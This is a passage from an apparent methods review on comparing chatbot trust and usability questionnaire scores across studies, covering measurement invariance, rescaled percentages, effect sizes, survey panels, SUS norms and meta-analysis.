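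Larger samples don't remove other differences between the studies. If A recommended films and B gave medical advice, B's users had more to lose by trusting it. If A's participants were students who used chatbots every day and B's were pensioners who had never tried one, the difference between the participants may explain the gap in trust. In both cases A's participants did trust their chatbot more, but the gap might have been the same if the researchers had swapped the chatbots.

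The gap can even appear when both groups trust their chatbots equally, because people in the two studies may use the questionnaire differently.

### Measurement invariance

Confirmatory factor analysis assumes that each person's answer to an item has this form:

answer = intercept + loading × construct + error

The construct is the person's actual trust, measured from an arbitrary zero point. The intercept is the average answer of people at that zero point. The loading is how much the answer rises with each extra point of trust, and the error is the random part of the answer.

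Suppose average trust is 0.5 in both studies and the loading is 1. The errors cancel out over many people, so if the intercept is 4.6 in A's study and 4.0 in B's, the average answers are 4.6 + 1 × 0.5 = 5.1 and 4.0 + 1 × 0.5 = 4.5. The whole gap of 0.6 comes from the intercepts. B's intercept might be lower because the participants avoid high numbers, or because they read a translation that replaced "confident" with a stronger word.

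Loadings can also differ between studies. If the loading is 1 in one study and 0.5 in the other, an improvement that raises trust by one point raises the score by one point in the first study and half a point in the second.

A scale has measurement invariance if it works the same way in all the groups being compared. Researchers test this by fitting one factor model to all the groups at once, then requiring more and more of its parameters to be equal across groups. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey about military AI in nine countries, tests four levels of invariance.

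| Level | What must be equal across groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | The general structure of people's answers |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Relationships, such as how strongly trust goes with use |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Averages |
| Strict | Also the amount of error in each item | Averages, with equally precise items |

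After each step, the researchers check how much worse the model fits. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) follows the usual convention that a level holds if the CFI falls by no more than .01 and the RMSEA rises by no more than .015. Comparing A's 5.1 with B's 4.5 requires the scalar level.

#### A shift that affects every item

The scalar test compares items with one another, so it can detect an odd item but not a habit that affects all of them. The table shows the average scores on three trust items in A's study and in two imaginary versions of B's study.

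| Item | A | B, one item shifted | B, every item shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am confident in the system | 5.1 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| The system is reliable | 5.1 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| I can trust the system | 5.1 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Average | 5.1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

If B scores lower on only the last item, no single difference in trust fits all three items, and the test should flag the last one. If B scores 0.6 lower on every item, a difference in trust fits perfectly, so the scale passes the test. The researcher then concludes that people trust B less, even if the scores are lower only because B's participants dislike high numbers.

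Researchers need information from outside the scale to rule this out. They could show both groups the same recorded chat and ask them to rate it. If B's participants also rate the recording 0.6 lower, the gap between A and B probably comes from how the two groups use the scale.

### Invariance tests of AI scales

Researchers have tested several AI scales for invariance. *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (2026) compares the English and Chinese versions of a questionnaire on how empathic a technology seems. Polat compares German and Turkish samples on a scale of teachers' perceptions of chatbots. *Construction and validation of the Emotional Trust in Artificial Intelligence Scale (CEIA)* compares men with women. The table also includes the two studies above and the Human–AI Trust Scale by Sun and colleagues.

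| Study | Groups | Equal loadings | Equal intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* | English and Chinese versions | Yes | Yes |
| *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* | Students by gender, subject and whether their parents went to college | Yes | Yes |
| Sun and colleagues | China and the United States | Yes | For some items |
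| Polat | German and Turkish samples | Yes | For some items |
| *Construction and validation of the Emotional Trust in Artificial Intelligence Scale (CEIA)* | Men and women | Yes | For some items |
| *Beyond Killer Robots* | Nine countries | Yes | Not with one factor, just about with two |

Factor loadings matched in every study, but intercepts often didn't. Researchers can therefore usually test whether trust is associated with use in both China and the United States, but they need more care when comparing how much people in each country trust AI.

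Whether support for military AI can be compared across the nine countries depends on how it is scored. The CFI fell by .015 when the researchers treated support as one factor, which exceeds the conventional limit, and by .009 when they separated lethal from non-lethal uses, which is just within it. Ranking the countries on one overall score would be unsafe, but ranking them separately on each kind of use is roughly defensible.

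When only some items' intercepts differ between groups, researchers can let those intercepts vary in the model and use the other items to make scores comparable. *Two-sided receptivity to conversational AI agents in online dating* (2026), a survey in two languages, identifies two items that work differently in English and recommends either this approach or comparing only the remaining items. The English version had only 232 respondents, so the test could easily have missed smaller differences in other items.

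A model can pass an invariance test and still fit both groups poorly, because the test only measures how much worse the fit becomes when parameters are forced to be equal across groups. In the study of students, the CFI was about .90 before the researchers forced any to be equal, well short of the usual .95.

Many translated scales haven't had the test. *GAAIS-J*, a Japanese version of a questionnaire on attitudes to AI, leaves it for later work. Ma and colleagues present the Chinese Bot Usability Scale (BUS-11) as enabling reliable cross-cultural comparisons, but also leave the test to future studies. One of its items shows why the test matters. The English item says that the chatbot's function was easy to detect, while the Chinese item says that its various functions are easy to find, and gives changing its language or avatar as examples. A bank's chatbot without such settings could score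 lower in Chinese for that reason alone.

Borsci and colleagues tested the scale in four other languages and found that average ratings did not differ by language. This is reassuring but weaker evidence than an invariance test, since a real difference in satisfaction and a difference in intercepts could cancel out. For the Italian version, *Ciao AI* (Borsci, Prati and colleagues, 2023) went further, using a multi-group factor analysis to check the effect of rewording one item.

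All the tests in the table compare groups of people. Comparing chatbot A with chatbot B also requires the scale to work the same way for both. "The system is reliable" might make users of a voice assistant think of dropped connections and users of a text chatbot think of wrong answers.

### Trust in scientists in 68 countries

A study asked 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions 12 questions about how trustworthy scientists are, and ranked the countries by average score. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (Yang and Ma, 2026) reanalysed the answers and found that the four-factor structure and the loadings held across countries, but the intercepts did not. Without that invariance, differences in average score may not reflect only differences in trust.

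Yang and Ma therefore used measurement alignment, which estimates each country's intercepts and loadings separately and looks for a solution in which most are nearly equal and only a few differ a lot. The method produced a usable solution for only two of the four factors, benevolence and openness. With the aligned scores, 62 of the 68 countries changed rank, by a median of three places and at most fifteen.

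Most of these rank changes came from dropping two factors. Yang and Ma also ranked countries by the plain average of the six remaining questions, and 62 countries changed rank there too. Only 36 countries changed rank between the plain and aligned versions of those six questions, typically by one place. The general order hardly changed in any version.

In the original study, people with more populist attitudes to science trusted scientists less. The aligned scores did not show this relationship, and the plain two-factor scores gave much the same result as the aligned ones, so the choice of questions again mattered more than the alignment.

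According to Yang and Ma, some researchers think the worry about invariance is exaggerated and that comparisons can be valid even when invariance is imperfect. Others reply that differences in measurement are hard to tell apart from real differences between groups. The country rankings of trust in scientists give each side some support. Any of them can be used to find which countries trust scientists most and least, but not to compare two countries a few places apart. Comparing chatbots A and B, which are 0.6 points apart, is more like the second case.

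### Turning scores into percentages

Researchers often convert scores from different scales to a common range from 0 to 100:

(score − lowest possible score) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score) × 100

When converted to a scale from 0 to 100, a trust score of 5.1 on a scale from 1 to 7 becomes (5.1 − 1) / 6 × 100 = 68.3, and 4.5 becomes 58.3. An average of 3.73 on a scale from 1 to 5 also becomes 68.3.

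Equal percentages can still reflect different opinions. Suppose a user agrees, but not strongly, that a chatbot is reliable. On a typical five-point scale she would choose 4 ("agree"), which converts to 75%. On a typical seven-point scale she would choose 6, which converts to 83.3%. If she only mildly agrees, she can choose 5 on the seven-point scale, which converts to 66.7%, but on the five-point scale she has to choose 3 (50%) or 4 (75%).

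The video study by Scharowski and colleagues allows a rough comparison between Hoffman's five-point scale and the seven-point Jian trust items, because the same people rated the same systems on both.

| Video | Hoffman's scale (0–100) | Jian trust items (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Good chatbot | 63.8 | 59.5 |
| Bad chatbot | 18.3 | 16.7 |
| Good car | 53.5 | 51.7 |
| Bad car | 16.3 | 17.7 |

Scores on the two scales are within about four points of each other, which is surprisingly close given their different questions and formats. But participants' average rating of the good chatbot on the situational trust questionnaire, which also runs from 1 to 7, converts to 74.8. That is 15 points above their Jian trust score for the same chatbot, a larger difference than the 10-point gap between A and B.

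Percentages also cause confusion because some researchers use a different formula and divide the score by the maximum, which turns a neutral 3 out of 5 into 60% instead of 50%. In *Human-Centered Evaluation of an LLM-Based Process Modeling Copilot* (Lauer, Pfeiffer and Mehdiyev, 2026), five experts rated their trust in a chatbot that draws diagrams of business processes. The average was 48.8%, well below the 60% that the researchers treated as acceptable. The published scores fit the formula that turns a neutral rating into 50%, so the average rating was 2.95 out of 5, almost exactly neutral. Dividing by the maximum would have given 59%. If the 60% threshold came from studies that divided by the maximum, the chatbot fell just short of it.

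### Standardised differences and the ends of the scale

Cohen's *d* is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of answers, so it does not depend on the scale's units. In the phone-assistant experiments described earlier, the gap between the competent and incompetent assistants was 1.60 points on the full Jian scale and 2.56 on the short form. Because answers also varied more on the short form, the values of *d* were closer, at 1.6 and 2.1.

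But *d* depends on how much participants' ratings vary. In the second survey by Sun and colleagues, ratings of how important generative AI was in daily life had a standard deviation of 0.78 in China and 1.78 in the United States. If trust ratings varied in the same way, a half-point improvement in both countries would give a *d* of 0.64 in China and 0.28 in the United States.

Unreliable scales also shrink *d*. A real effect of 0.80 will appear as about 0.76 on a scale with a reliability of .90, and as about 0.57 on a single question with a reliability of .50. Two studies of the same improvement can therefore produce different values of *d* because one team asked more questions.

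On a scale from 1 to 7, people who would give 8 also have to give 7. Researchers call this a ceiling effect, and the same problem at the bottom of the scale a floor effect. Suppose opinions are spread around their average by one point and an improvement raises everyone's opinion by one point. If the average opinion was 4, the average rating rises by 0.99. If it was 6, the average rating rises by only 0.68, because many people were already at or near the top (the calculation ignores rounding to whole numbers). A new feature will therefore seem less valuable in a chatbot that users already like. Dividing by the spread of the ratings doesn't correct this reliably, because the ceiling reduces the spread too.

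### Ratings of the same chatbot over time

People's standards change as they gain experience. A woman who rated her chatbot 5 for trust in January may try a better one in March and rate the first one 4 in June, although it hasn't changed. Trust scores can also stay flat when a company improves a chatbot and its users raise their expectations just as fast. In the two-week test of the therapy chatbot CaiTI, steady ratings could mean that nothing changed or that two changes cancelled out.

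A recorded conversation can also help researchers detect changes in users' standards. Suppose users rate both their chatbot and the recording at 5.0 in January. In June they rate the updated chatbot 5.0 again but the same recording only 4.4. If the recording's score fell only because users' standards rose, the chatbot has improved by about 0.6 by January's standards. Researchers can also ask users in June how they would now rate the January version, but this relies on memory.

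Differences in experience also make it harder to compare groups of users. Ma and colleagues found that people who had used chatbots before gave slightly higher BUS-11 ratings than people who hadn't (3.64 against 3.46 out of 5), and took this as a sign that the scale detects real differences in familiarity. Experienced users may find chatbots easier to use, but they may also have lower expectations after many bad chats, which would make the scale work differently in the two groups. Separating these explanations would require at least an invariance test.

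### Online panels and answers written by AI

Many of these studies recruit people from online panels, whose members answer questionnaires for pay. Sun and colleagues used the panel Credamo in China and Prolific in the United States. In their second survey, the average age was 32 in China and 42 in the United States, and women made up 68% of the Chinese sample and 52% of the American one. A difference in trust between the samples could therefore be due to age or gender rather than country.

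Two samples from the same panel can also differ. American participants rated the importance of generative AI in their daily lives an average of 2.94 in the first survey and 4.87 in the second, though both ran between November 2024 and April 2025. The researchers excluded 35 people from the second survey for failing checks, such as whether they had ever used generative AI, but that is far too few to explain the difference. Unless the question's format changed, generative AI was much more important to the people who signed up for the second survey. If one paper had tested chatbot A on the second sample and another had tested chatbot B on the first, A would probably have had an advantage.

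#### When an AI answers

Some answers may come from AI agents rather than people. *Avenir-UX* (Tan, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uses a website, comments as it goes and then fills in the System Usability Scale (SUS). In one test, the agent got stuck choosing dates and group size while checking whether permits were available at a camp in an American national park, and it gave the site 55 out of 100. The researchers use the agent openly as a cheap substitute for test users, but a member of a paid survey panel could secretly use a similar one to earn money from questionnaires.

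Secret use of AI agents could produce the whole gap between A and B. If people in A's study gave an average score of 4.5, but 40% of the answers came from AI agents that gave an average of 6, the published average would be .6 × 4.5 + .4 × 6 = 5.1. A share of 40% is high, but even 10% would raise the average by 0.15 points, more than the effect of adding source links in Li and Aral's AI search experiment (0.091).

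In a randomised experiment, the AI answers would raise both groups' averages equally, so the bias would mostly cancel out. But if 10% of the answers came from agents that rated every chatbot the same, the difference between the groups would shrink by a tenth.

The usual quality checks were designed to catch careless people, so an AI agent that reads every question will probably pass an attention check. Its answers may also look excellent in a factor analysis, since the Americans that De Duro and colleagues simulated with GPT-4 produced coherent factors. An agent can also wait long enough to meet a minimum completion time, while honest people who answer quickly can be excluded. Ma and colleagues excluded questionnaires that took less than five minutes, which was only 20 seconds below the average in their pilot. They assigned three chatbots to each of 214 people, which would have given 642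 questionnaires, but analysed 438 because the rest were incomplete, too fast or never submitted.

Researchers who host the chatbot can better check whether participants used it, by comparing questionnaire answers with the chat log. Someone who rates a chatbot's answers as accurate but never sent it a message can't be describing a real chat. Questions about what the chatbot said are less useful for this, since many participants in the Turkish BUS-11 study couldn't recall the chatbot's goodbye.

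It is unclear whether an AI's ratings of a product match people's. Tan and colleagues cite a comparison on 30 user interfaces in which AI models judged the overall design moderately well but were weak at judging ease of use, which is most of what the SUS measures. Their own test involved one website and no human users, so the score of 55 can't show whether AI and human ratings agree.

### Ranking people and ranking chatbots

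Most of the statistical methods in this field come from psychology, where tests are used to rank people, for example by intelligence or anxiety. But designers who use questionnaires usually want to rank products. Schmettow (2026), in *The Designometricon*, illustrates the difference with a paper that introduced rating scales for the ergonomics of school chairs. The scales were tested on many participants, but everyone sat on the same chair, so the data couldn't show whether the scales distinguish good chairs from bad ones.

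A trust scale can have a Cronbach's alpha of 1 and still fail to rank chatbots. Suppose Ann gives every chatbot 6 on every trust item, Ben gives 4 and Cara gives 2. Each person's score is the same on every item, so alpha is 1, but every chatbot averages 4.

A complete set of ratings has separate dimensions for people, items and products. To measure how consistently a scale ranks people, researchers average each person's ratings on each item across products, then calculate alpha from a table with one row per person. To measure how consistently it ranks products, they average across people instead and calculate alpha from a table with one row per product. Schmettow calls these the psychometric and designometric perspectives.

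A chapter of Schmettow's book, *The designometric perspective and the psychometric fallacies*, describes a simulation in which 20 people rated how cool 20 designs were. The people differed ten times as much in how readily they called something cool as the designs differed in coolness. Alpha was .92 across people but only .07 across designs, so a high alpha across people is no evidence that a scale can rank products. The low alpha across designs doesn't prove that such a scale is bad, since the designs were nearly identical and there was little to detect.

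The chapter also compares the two kinds of alpha for eight real scales, which people used to rate pictures such as website home pages and robot faces. The table shows five of these scales.

| Scale | Products | Alpha across people | Alpha across products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 48 | .57 | .97 |
| Hedonism | 48 | .63 | .97 |
| Usability | 48 | .65 | .87 |
| Eeriness | 127 | .81 | .88 |
| Credibility | 76 | .43 | .54 |

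All eight scales did better across products than across people, the opposite of the simulation's result, and the researchers conclude that users of these scales had been underrating them. This may not apply to chatbots. Home pages range from beautiful to ugly, and people can see the difference in half a second. Many current chatbots write equally fluent answers, so a set of them may be closer to the simulation's nearly identical designs.

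#### The Bot Usability Scale across 44 chatbots

The BUS-11 is one of the few chatbot questionnaires that researchers have examined using both differences between people and differences between chatbots. Two of its developers, Simone Borsci and Martin Schmettow, reanalysed 3,186 observations of 44 chatbots. That is a large data set for studying differences between people, but ranking chatbots requires averaging each one's ratings, which leaves 44 rows. If two items correlate at .50 across 44 chatbots, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about .24 to .69. Factor analysis depends on dozens of such correlations, so even this data set shows only imprecisely how chatbots differ.

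*Conversational agents*, a student thesis by Wermter (2023), reports that the reanalysis pointed to four factors instead of the original five. For the thesis, 47 people sorted the BUS-11 items into groups that made sense to them. Their groups matched the four factors only under a lenient rule that counted 30% agreement as enough. The four-factor model also failed to fit new answers.

Two more theses tested the factors both across people and across chatbots. *Evaluating the Chatbot Usability Scale* confirms the five factors across 137 people but not across 22 chatbots, though so few chatbots make the second result weak. Bekmanis (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agents*, also confirmed them across people and found signs of fewer factors across chatbots. Chatbots could plausibly differ in fewer ways than people's opinions do, because a company that invests in its chatbot probably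 improves its clarity, memory and accuracy together. These qualities would then rise and fall together across chatbots even if individual users tell them apart.

A team comparing two chatbots in one randomised experiment doesn't need to show that its scale can rank chatbots in general. If the scores differ clearly between the two, the scale can evidently distinguish them. The number of chatbots tested matters when researchers make the general claim. The video study by Scharowski and colleagues had 1,485 participants but only two chatbots.

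Researchers can test a scale on many chatbots without having each person try them all. *The designometric perspective and the psychometric fallacies* suggests having each participant rate, for example, a different ten out of 100 products. Averaging over people then gives every product a rating on every item.

### Norms

Norms are typical scores for judging whether a new score is high or low. The SUS has the best-known norms, with an average score of about 68. Jeff Sauro and James Lewis drew up a grading curve for it from 446 studies with more than 5,000 responses. The table shows a condensed version of the curve, which Tan and colleagues reproduce.

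| SUS score | Grade | Position among the studies (percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Above 84.1 | A+ | 96–100 |
| 78.9–84.0 | A− and A | 85–95 |
| 72.6–78.8 | B−, B and B+ | 65–84 |
| 62.7–72.5 | C−, C and C+ | 35–64 |
| 51.7–62.6 | D | 15–34 |
| Below 51.7 | F | 0–14 |

A score of 55, like the one the AI agent gave the permit website, is therefore a D, even though it is above the middle of the scale. Most systems score well over 50, so readers who think of 55 as average will overrate the system.

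Most studies can't estimate a system's average score precisely enough to justify a single grade. With 30 participants and a typical standard deviation of 15 points, an average of 77.5 has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, which covers every grade from C+ to A. The curve applies to a system's average score, not to one person's score.

The SUS grading curve suits chatbots less well than websites, because most chatbots are easy to learn and ease of learning raises SUS scores. If most chatbots gain several points this way, a chatbot that scores 68, the average for all systems, is below average for chatbots. Nobody appears to have published a grading curve for chatbots alone.

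Researchers sometimes judge a score against the average for a different questionnaire. Lauer and colleagues compared their chatbot's score of 67.2 on the Chatbot Usability Questionnaire (CUQ) with a benchmark of 68, which they attribute to validation studies of the CUQ. But 68 is also the average score on the System Usability Scale (SUS), and the chatbot WeightMentor scored almost nine points lower on the CUQ than on the SUS. If other chatbots show the same gap, one with an average SUS score would get about 59 on the CUQ, and 67.2 would be a good result. With only five raters, the margin of error runs from about 58 to 76, which includes both 59 and 68, so the score doesn't show whether the chatbot is above or below average.

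Norms for chatbots would need to cover many chatbots and a stated population of users. They would also need regular updating, because people's expectations rise as chatbots improve. Compared with an average from 2023, a chatbot released in 2026 would probably look better than it is.

### Direct comparisons and meta-analysis

The surest way to find out whether people trust chatbot A more than chatbot B is to test both in one experiment, with the same questionnaire and tasks, and assign participants to them at random. This removes the other differences between the two papers, though the scale itself may still work differently for each chatbot.

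A reader who has only the two papers can sometimes compare A and B through a third chatbot. Suppose both teams also tested chatbot C:

| Study | New chatbot | Chatbot C | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First paper | A: 5.1 | 4.3 | 0.8 |
| Second paper | B: 4.5 | 3.4 | 1.1 |

The second paper's participants gave lower ratings to everything, and B beat C by more than A did. The best estimate is now that people trust B 0.3 points more than A. This assumes that both studies used the same version of C and that the type of user and task doesn't change how much better one chatbot is than another. The estimate also combines the errors of four averages. With 50 people per chatbot and a standard deviation of 1.3, its margin of error is about 0.7 points, so the comparison can't show which chatbot people trust more. It does show that the original gap of 0.6 was not good evidence that people trust A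 more.

Raw averages from two studies can be compared directly only if the studies used the same wording, answer format and scoring, with similar tasks and participants. The comparison also needs evidence of scalar invariance, which anyone can test if both teams publish every participant's answer to every item. Few pairs of chatbot studies meet these conditions.

Meta-analysis, a statistical method for combining the results of many studies, avoids part of the problem by using the differences between groups instead of each group's average score. For example, each study might compare a chatbot that cites its sources with one that doesn't. The analyst converts each difference to a *d* and gives more weight to the more precise studies. If a study with 50 people per group finds a *d* of 0.6 and a study with 200 per group finds 0.2, the weighted result is about 0.28, while a simple average would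 be 0.40.

To compare scores from different experiments, the analyst needs the average score, the spread of scores and the number of people in each group. If some people filled in more than one questionnaire, the number of questionnaires can't be used as the number of people. The analyst also has to check which end of each answer scale is favourable.

The studies also have to measure the same construct. If source links raised users' confidence in a chatbot's accuracy but lowered their belief in its kindness, averaging the two effects could give a number close to zero. It is safer to analyse the two separately, or to test whether the effect depends on the scale. That requires several studies per scale, which are scarce because researchers use many different questionnaires.
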